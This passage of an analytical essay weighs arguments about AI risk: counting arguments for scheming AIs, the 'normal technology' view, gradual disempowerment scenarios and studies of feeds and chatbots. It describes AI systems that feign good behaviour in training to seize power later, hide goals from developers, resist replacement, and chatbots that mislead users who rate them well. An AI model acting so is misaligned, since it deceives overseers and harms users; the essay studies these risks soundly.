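The economist Bryan Caplan objected on similar grounds in 2016, after Yudkowsky asked which of four statements he denied: AIs are not automatically nice; an AI could hurt people without hating them, because it could use the same resources; AIs might gain capability very quickly or end up far ahead of people; and unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. Caplan accepted the first two, but found rapid gains implausible and rejected the conclusion. On rapid gains, he sided with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

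Caplan's main point was that "not automatically nice" describes every creature and group, including humanity, so it is a flimsy reason to worry. The conclusion needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that premise plausible, but only because many governments would build nasty AIs on purpose, and this frightened him no more than nasty governments already did. He thought a greater role for AIs might even be an improvement, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

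Caplan is right that the argument needs the stronger premise, but his reason for blaming only governments is weaker. As one commenter pointed out, he had just agreed that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could hurt people in pursuit of resources, which suggests that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident. Another commenter had repaired software bugs that corrupted hard drives and firmware, but every repair began by restoring a backup, which we couldn't do for the world.

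One sceptical reader gave each of the four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. Multiplying them this way assumes that the statements are independent, but one of them, the argument's conclusion, is supposed to follow from the other three. Even a 6% chance of the end of the world would be alarming, so showing that it isn't almost certain doesn't show that the risk is negligible.

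### The counting argument and its parody

Some pessimists try to show that a possible threat is also likely by counting the kinds of AI that training could produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the best-known version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. It can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, since behaving well in training serves nearly all such goals, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

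Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that overfits has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. There are far more ways to fail on new examples than to succeed, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A table of answers, right or wrong, assigns one of those sums to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables, or about 10^430,100,828. Training on 992 problems fixes 992 entries and leaves about 10^430,096,561 tables that match the training data. Nearly all give nonsense for the other pairs. Yet the network in the experiment learned to add pairs it had never seen.

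Networks can represent the nonsense tables. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for fitting their training data while doing badly on examples outside it. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%, although the bad networks were close by in parameter space. Training evidently favours some solutions very strongly over others.

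Belrose and Pope say both counting arguments rest on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them fair. Carlsmith told them he prefers a vaguer version: there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight. They reply that there are also lots of ways to overfit. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

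### How the answer depends on what one counts

A post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the trouble with indifference using Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord, so "random" has no definite meaning until we specify the method. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

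The same thing happens with goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could end up with any of 1,000 goals and that exactly one is friendly. If all are equally likely, the chance of a friendly AI is 0.1%. Now suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, so that a goal n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the friendly goal takes 5 bits to describe and the others take 15 each, the friendly goal has a weight of 1/32 and the other 999 have a combined weight of 999/32,768, so the chance is about 51%. If instead the friendly goal takes 15 bits and the others take 10 each, the chance falls to about 1 in 32,000. The list of goals is the same in each case, and the chance changes only because the assumption about training does.

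Defenders of counting accept that a measure is needed but argue that the parody uses a bad one. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for counting the settings of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, instead of the tables of answers. If a network has 100 bits of weights and memorising the training answers takes 60, the other 40 can take any value, which gives 2^40 ways to memorise. If the general rule for addition takes only 20 bits, there are 2^80 ways to implement it, about a trillion times as many. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

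Counting the possible settings, weighted by simplicity, may also predict trouble with goals, since far more settings would produce some goal or other than would produce helpfulness in particular. But a critic in the same discussion asked what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the true figure is close to 0.6. The criticism seems correct, because a count with the right weights is just a probability estimate, and the hard part is finding the weights.

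### What training leaves open

The better reply to the parody is that training selects for behaviour, and the same behaviour may fit many goals. Developers can detect an overfitted adding machine by giving it new sums, because it gets them wrong. New tests wouldn't expose a schemer, an AI that understood its situation and wanted something unrelated to its task, because it would keep answering correctly for as long as that served its purposes. Trained networks' success on new examples is therefore much weaker evidence about their goals than about their arithmetic.

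This reply applies only to systems capable of scheming. The commenter who argued for it most strongly agreed that counting reveals almost nothing about other systems, and that deception takes extra computation because a deceiver must track both the truth and its story. Simpler mismatches can arise without deception. One game-playing program, trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge, learned to go right instead of to fetch the coin, though moving the coin in a few per cent of training rounds fixed the problem.

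Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system has a separate "goal" that training could get wrong. They treat talk of goals as a summary of patterns in behaviour. Their example is a hospital planning program that generates many possible plans for an operation, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest score. They argue that if it searches through enough plans, it will exploit quirks in the scoring rather than blackmail the hospital's managers. For example, it might tell staff to clean the operating room over and over and never operate. This is a good argument against assuming that stronger search always produces a cunning plot. But the program is still an unfriendly optimiser, because the patient never gets the operation.

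In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that the minds engineers can build soon fill only a very small part of the vast space of possible minds that Yudkowsky describes. Few learning methods work well, and nearly all the training data comes from human text. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. Pope adds that behaviour is easiest to instil when there are many examples of it. The internet contains countless examples of people acting on human values but none of anyone copying a strawberry cell by cell, which is Yudkowsky's favourite test task for an AI. Still, similar learning methods and training data do not guarantee similar aims, since humans share a brain design and a culture, yet some have become tyrants.

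In the discussion below *counting arguments in ai safety*, its author compares AI training with natural selection. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, almost none would produce one with legs. Most would produce something like a blob of brain. Real clever animals nonetheless tend to have legs, because natural selection favours them. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours "don't kill us" in the same way. A defender of counting in that discussion gave illustrative odds of one in an astronomically large number that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, roughly 20% for a network first trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. Even on these figures, the chance that a network is friendly depends almost entirely on how it is trained, rather than on how many of the possible networks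 are friendly.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this argument starts in the wrong place. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because each stage of the process can happen only so fast. After a method such as the large language model is invented, companies must turn it into products, people must decide to use them, and organisations and laws must change to fit.

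Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so each step between the laboratory and the world is a chance to prevent harm. Many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. The guide also notes that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which suggests that a company can remove some barriers with a software update.

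The second part of the case is that intelligence is not the same as power. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that games such as Go and Diplomacy are designed to reward strategic reasoning, while real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because the president is the best strategist alive. On this view, the stamp-collecting device in the previous section is powerful because of an unstated assumption that a clever enough stream of data can make the world do anything.

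Narayanan and Kapoor add that people extend their biological abilities with tools, including AI, so the relevant contest is between an AI and people equipped with AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of explosive AI progress, replied that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting skill because evolution on the savannah never selected for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit they mean comes from the world's unpredictability, and that trained forecasters with simple tools are already close to it. Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against professionals to never losing one. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important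 tasks are like Go or chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a decisive advantage.

The strongest version of the argument doesn't require AI systems to have good goals. A system with bad goals would still have to act through banks, laboratories, power stations and officials, any of which could refuse it or shut it off. Catastrophe would therefore require many safeguards to fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so does not look especially hard.

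The argument has two weaknesses. It relies on people keeping those safeguards in place even when removing one would be profitable. The original essay also presents the outcome it describes as the median, but gives no probabilities. Someone could accept that median and still think, as Pope did when he wrote his objections, that the chance of doom is around 5%.

### How the argument changed in 2026

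Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but now give more attention to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to it, and that limits outside the system would keep it from leading to superintelligence even if they got there. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as holding "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

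Narayanan goes further in a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI now does. He expects no sudden break even if AI can complete every task that people can specify. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers for the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely. This human bottleneck also keeps people in control. He thinks that control could break down in a fully closed loop, with no people in it, and he suggests regulating such loops directly. This is a substantial concession to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who have long seen the danger there. The remaining dispute is about how likely such a loop is and whether anyone can stop it from forming.

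In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues also cite self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers but still facing resistance. In 2016 Caplan wrote that he would be grateful to have such cars within ten years. They arrived within that time, but allowing them onto the roads has been slow.

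Critics read the year differently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the only fundamental question left is whether AI will come to cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AIs. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and train on the recordings, so theahura thinks the burden of proof now lies with those who say that some ability will stay out of reach. If AIs can manage AIs, Narayanan's human bottleneck would last only as long as people insisted on it.

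The figures on the pace of AI progress are inconclusive. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

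Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Both are measured by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a constant gap would only delay the forecasts. Naam reports that the gap is growing, which is a more serious problem for anyone who expects an imminent intelligence explosion.

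### What would change each side's mind

Some of the sceptics' predictions are easy to test. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about human limits if AI systems clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or could reliably persuade people to act against their own interests. An AI that did open-ended research to the standard of expert reviewers would remove one of their reasons for doubting recursive self-improvement. But the guide warns that a breakthrough in capability alone shouldn't count against them, since their thesis is about effects on society. Evidence against that thesis would be institutions transformed in months, or an AI system getting past outside limits its operators were trying to enforce. The guide adds that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

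Belrose and Pope hold that a system's goals come from patterns in its training data. An AI that persistently pursued a goal absent from its data, and hid this from its developers, would be strong evidence against their view. Even one clear case would be hard to reconcile with their estimate of 0.1%.

Critics often say that the pessimists make no comparable commitments. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could falsify. Yudkowsky did offer one test in his 2016 reply to Caplan, who had asked for a dated probability. He declined to name a year, saying only that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. But he wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still normal two years after an AI could match people at everything an hour's conversation can test. He would even be shocked if such an AI appeared at all before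 the end of the world. The AI systems of 2026 come much closer to passing an hour's test of that kind than his remark would suggest. This should count somewhat against his picture of a sudden leap, but it is weaker evidence about what a far stronger system would want.

Good behaviour by today's systems can't reassure the pessimists much, because they expect a system with bad goals to behave well until it is strong enough to take control. They could change their minds if researchers learned to read a system's goals from its internal workings and found them to be good. Years of good conduct by systems that plainly could have taken control could also persuade them, but nobody can gather that evidence without first running the risk that such a system does take control.

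## The case that the harm comes slowly, through many optimisers

Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by the institutions that an AI system with bad goals would have to work through. Other writers expect the trouble to start in those institutions. They think the more likely threat is that many AI systems, each doing roughly what its owner wanted, could gradually leave people with less say over where society is heading, even if no machine ever attacked anyone.

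### Companies and markets as optimisers

A company that pursues profit fits the definition of an optimisation process fairly well. It steers towards a number, keeps doing so when employees leave, and considers human good only where that is profitable or the law requires it. The science fiction writer Charles Stross has described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, argued in 2017 that technology executives who fear a superintelligence with one goal and no restraint are picturing their own companies. In 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly compared AI to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a complicated society to prices and categories.

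In The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, Phil Tinline traces modern optimisation to the Second World War and the Pentagon. In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig was planning for the US Air Force and had too many possible plans to compare one by one. His simplex algorithm made such problems solvable, provided somebody first stated the goal as a number. Engineers, managers and economists took up optimisation, and could then easily ignore whatever the number left out. Tinline's examples include companies that pollute or squeeze pay, and China's "zero Covid" policy, under which the state sealed sick people in their homes. But an optimiser can also work within constraints, and Tinline suggests that a government could set strict limits on inequality and accept some loss of efficiency.

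The usual reply to the comparison is that companies and states consist of people, act slowly and answer to regulators. Employees can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. When a decision has to pass through several committees, its opponents have time to organise. Governments have banned child labour and leaded petrol, although both did harm for decades first. Existing optimisers have done a lot of damage without ending human control, which suggests that people can survive unfriendly optimisation when it is slow and depends on them. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit have each tried to work out whether AI would take away those two protections.

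### Christiano: getting what we can measure

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, described one mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because votes are easy to count. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error can't improve that help much, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded.

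Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we achieve easily measured goals and how well we achieve others. In his view, it will help more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime, and more with raising the satisfaction people report than with improving their lives.

A police force, for example, might be judged by the number of complaints it receives, a measurable proxy for what people want. At first the force lowers that number by preventing crime. Later it becomes easier to hide failures, discourage complaints and create a false sense of security. Christiano expects companies to change in the same way, with profit coming to depend on manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors would own ever more valuable shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was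 having the effects they intended.

People would notice some of this and repair the proxies, which Christiano thinks would work for a while. Eventually the economy would become too complicated to repair by reasoning, so the repairs would also have to come from trial and error, judged by another measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Since looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals, and people really would be getting richer for some time, informed observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". The second half of the essay covers influence-seeking systems that could cause a sudden breakdown.

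### Ngo's objections

Christiano's essay offers a story but no data. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that such a large claim needed much better support. New technologies usually do more good than harm, and people tend to stop uses that are clearly harmful. Google optimises its search engine largely for things it can measure, yet the engine has greatly improved people's access to information. We should also expect a catastrophe worse than any before it to meet more opposition than earlier ones did.

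Ngo then questioned the steps. A police system would need broad planning ability to hide its failures from surveys, journalists and hostile politicians. A system with that ability and that aim would be a misaligned general agent, which is the standard worry about AI, not a separate one. It should also be easier to train a very general system to pursue vague goals, just as people can follow vague instructions. Ngo also saw little pressure on institutions to optimise so hard, since politicians ignore most economists' advice on raising GDP and the largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves. Millions of optimisers with different goals might mostly cancel one another out, and a highly automated economy could be easier to monitor than today's.

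Christiano replied that the systems he meant were never narrow or simple, and might understand the world in detail. The people choosing them would be the ones working by trial and error, because they could see a system's results but not the reasons for them. He also denied assuming that competition would get fiercer. He argued that organisations with measurable goals are better at pursuing them, so they come to control a growing share of resources.

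Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all resources belongs to organisations with easily measured goals and grows by 4% a year, while the other half grows by 2%. After a century, the owners of the slower-growing half are about seven times as rich, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 13%. Christiano did not think the benefits of AI answered his argument, because people could gain a great deal and still lose most of their relative influence over the future.

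Ngo pointed out that someone could have made the same complaint about human muscle a few centuries ago. Christiano answered that engines serve all long-term goals about equally well, whereas automated reasoning may serve some much better than others.

By the end, much of the disagreement was about the feedback used to train a system and the feedback used to decide whether to keep it in use. Training takes enormous numbers of judgements, so each has to be cheap. Developers can spend far more on each judgement about whether to keep a finished system, and one participant put the difference at 1,000 to 10,000 times. Ngo thought that these expensive checks, which can also cover longer periods, would catch bad behaviour because the system would never have learned to game them. Christiano thought that both kinds of feedback measure how good something looks to people rather than how good it is. Ngo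 became more sympathetic to Christiano's view but still doubted that gradual harm would end in catastrophe, since people could go on replacing bad systems with better ones. Christiano accepted that the end might be abrupt, coming when people tried to replace the systems and failed.

Ngo has turned out to be largely right on one point, that developers are not limited to goals they can measure. The AI systems of 2026 follow loosely worded instructions well. But someone still has to choose the instructions, and a company that relies on subscriptions for its income can ask a perfectly obedient AI to increase them. The gap between what people measure and what they want then comes from the company rather than the AI.

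### Critch: processes that don't depend on who runs them

Critch, another AI safety researcher, approached the problem through competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His introductory example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and different people may lead at different times. Critch calls such a process *robust*, because it survives interference, and *agent-agnostic*, because it doesn't matter who fills which role. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's.

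This robustness is like that of Flint's building crew, which rebuilds a wall that someone has knocked down, but Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent. He looks instead for the feedback that keeps it on course, which in an economy is competition.

His main story is the "Production Web". Software companies sell a tool that helps managers make profitable decisions. It soon does most of the managers' work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms start trading mainly with one another, replace their remaining workers on generous terms and supply people with cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and courts see no injury to consumers. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms keep producing until they have used up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

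Critch then varies the story. In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax the reporting rules to attract business and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax theirs as well or lose importance. Each version ends the same way, and Critch concludes that making any one company or AI system safe might not help, because a less careful one would take its place. He recommends reducing competitive pressure, designing better ways for organisations to cooperate, and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

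The three versions show that the ending doesn't depend on who automates first, but not that it is likely, since Critch has governments fail in all of them. Critch himself gives examples of robust processes that protect people, such as the routines of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and he cites research on industries that have raced towards higher standards.

The last stage of the story is the weakest. While firms sell to people, they have a reason to keep their customers alive and able to pay. Critch's firms stop needing customers because their real objectives, which are opaque and come from training, reward production in general. So the story depends, at least at the end, on AI systems acquiring the wrong goals. Without that assumption, the Production Web looks more like an economy that serves whoever owns it, which could still be very bad for everyone else.

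### Kulveit and colleagues: what happens when institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought. Nobody has seen a society without that dependence, so it is easy to overlook how much it contributes.

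Firms need workers, so wages reach most households, whose spending then influences what firms produce. In culture, people make and pass on the songs, beliefs and customs, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would have trouble spreading. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that orders its army to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers will refuse. AI could make firms, cultures and states less dependent on people by doing the work better or more cheaply. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as managers, audiences and ministers kept choosing the better or cheaper option.

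The three systems also affect one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence law, for example, and the new laws can make them wealthier still. People who hoped to correct the economy through the state might find that the state had come to depend on automated companies for revenue. If nothing stops this process, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to end up unable to command resources or influence events, and possibly unable to get enough to live on.

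This answers the objection that companies and bureaucracies consist of people. So far they have, and this has restrained them in important ways, but automation would change that.

The closest historical parallel is the *rentier state*, a country whose government gets its revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxes. Such governments are often less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, because it remained a strong democracy as it grew rich from oil. Its democratic institutions were stable before it found the oil, which gives some hope that a country could protect its institutions in advance. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so its example doesn't test the full version of the argument.

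Some historical evidence also counts against the claim that institutions respond mainly to those they need. Ngo noted that slaves, women, colonised peoples and animals came to be treated better although they started with little power. He attributed most of these changes to the moral concerns of people who already held power, backed by public opinion. Britain, for example, ended its slave trade at great expense. If he is right, people who had become economically useless might still be treated well. But the powerful in those cases were humans who could be shamed or persuaded, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, machines would make many of the decisions.

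*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios, including this one, take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The point is fair, because if AI systems keep needing human supervisors, as Narayanan expects, institutions will keep needing people. The scenario requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere, and evidence about today's systems bears on it only indirectly.

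### When a loss of influence becomes permanent

People who lose influence often regain it, so the loss is not always a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scale of human influence over civilisation from 0 to 1. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A country under a dictator may score close to 0 for decades and then recover. By the same test, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered.

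In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how the second condition might come about. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees", a workforce much more powerful than humanity. It could block an attempt to undo the arrangement, and people would have no other way to get the work done. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI workers, would oppose going back.

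Delegation on a much smaller scale is already hard to reverse. Old banking systems, for example, are difficult to replace even though their software doesn't resist. An irreversible loss therefore seems to need either AI systems that act to protect their position, which makes the slow threat partly a sudden one, or dependence so deep that switching the systems off would kill large numbers of people. The second possibility doesn't require any hostility, but it does require governments to let the dependence grow without keeping a fallback.

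Evidence from existing technology can support the case to different degrees. The weakest evidence would show only that automated optimisation steers what people do or believe. Stronger evidence would show that the steering harms them. The full argument requires evidence that they can't reverse the harm.

### Evidence from social media feeds

A social media platform ranks posts by predicted clicks, likes and comments, and shows each user the ones that score highest. Ngo described Facebook's feed as steering the future, in a weak sense, towards political polarisation. Christiano disagreed because nobody chooses the posts for their long-term political effect. In his view, the feed steers the world towards polarisation roughly as a toaster steers it towards toast. Feeds are still among the best places to study the effects of optimising a proxy, because researchers can run randomised experiments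 on them.

Ranking systems direct people's attention. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a simulated version of Reddit's page of popular posts. Lower-ranked posts received about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Their opinions of the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality didn't change, so the experiment shows steering but no sign of harm.

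A ranking can also favour one political side without anyone intending it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined Twitter before it became X and found that the engagement-ranked feed showed right-leaning accounts more often, and left-leaning accounts less often, than one would expect from the accounts participants followed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme content. The experiment provides some evidence of harm, but under artificial conditions.

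The effects measured on real platforms have been small. Several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election restored chronological feeds, limited reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. A later experiment on X did detect an effect after ranking hostile political posts lower in people's feeds for ten days.

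In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test. They recruited desktop users of Facebook, Reddit or X and asked them to install a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts. For about six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One favoured posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning, and another added news from credible sources.

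Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. The gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that growth. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

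This experiment suggests that ordinary feeds do a little harm and that a platform could undo some of it. It also counts against the idea that competition forces platforms to keep the harmful version, because a company could adopt a feed like these while losing little or no user time. Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time spent on X rose by 0.32. The true effects might be larger, because the extension didn't work on phones and a platform-wide change would also alter what people choose to post.

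*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that produced the result most favourable to the pessimists. The researchers randomly assigned active X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way produced no comparable change. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

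So switching off an optimiser does not necessarily undo its effects, because people's own choices may carry them forward. Whether a conservative shift is a harm depends on one's politics, and neither switch affected hostility between the parties. The users could also have unfollowed those accounts at any time. The experiment shows lasting steering, but not irreversible harm.

### Evidence from conversations with AI

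A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument for each person. In a 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations changed people's stated opinions. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its replies with information, made it more persuasive but its claims less accurate. That matches Christiano's example of persuading Bob instead of helping him find the truth. But the researchers set out to make the models persuasive, so the study shows what somebody could do with chatbots, not what chatbots do when people use them for other things.

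In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary use of AI. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They define people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. For example, someone might ask an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, then submit it even though it doesn't express what they think. They don't count losing a skill by itself, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS.

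Researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They could seldom tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe form was distortion of reality, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

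Fewer transcripts showed signs of actual harm. People acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Some came to believe that a conspiracy was watching them, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since many people would never come back to report their regret. They also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality.

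Users often wanted this treatment. They typically asked for a verdict or a script and rarely pushed back. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values and noticed. This is good evidence for part of Christiano's mechanism, namely that an easily collected measure of satisfaction can reward a chatbot for misleading people who don't find out.

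In the next step of the mechanism, developers optimise for that measure. The evidence on this step is more reassuring. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic *preference model*, a program that scores responses during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and used the model to choose the best. Choosing from more responses didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the preference model didn't correct the problem, but it also didn't magnify it as raw user ratings might have.

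The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. The chatbot may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have received worse advice from friends or the internet. It also doesn't track people from one conversation to the next, so it can't detect a gradual loss of judgement.

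The evidence establishes that chatbots influence people's beliefs and actions, and that this sometimes hurts them. Some of the damage, such as a broken relationship or lost money, may be permanent for the person concerned, but the evidence doesn't show irreversible harm to society. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to the larger scenario, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI writes, economic and cultural work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

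### Evidence from groups of AI agents

Critch's argument concerns what happens between agents, so studies of one person and one chatbot cannot test it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who share a limited resource. Either a single AI coordinator served everyone, or each person had their own AI agent and the agents could message one another. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five advanced models.

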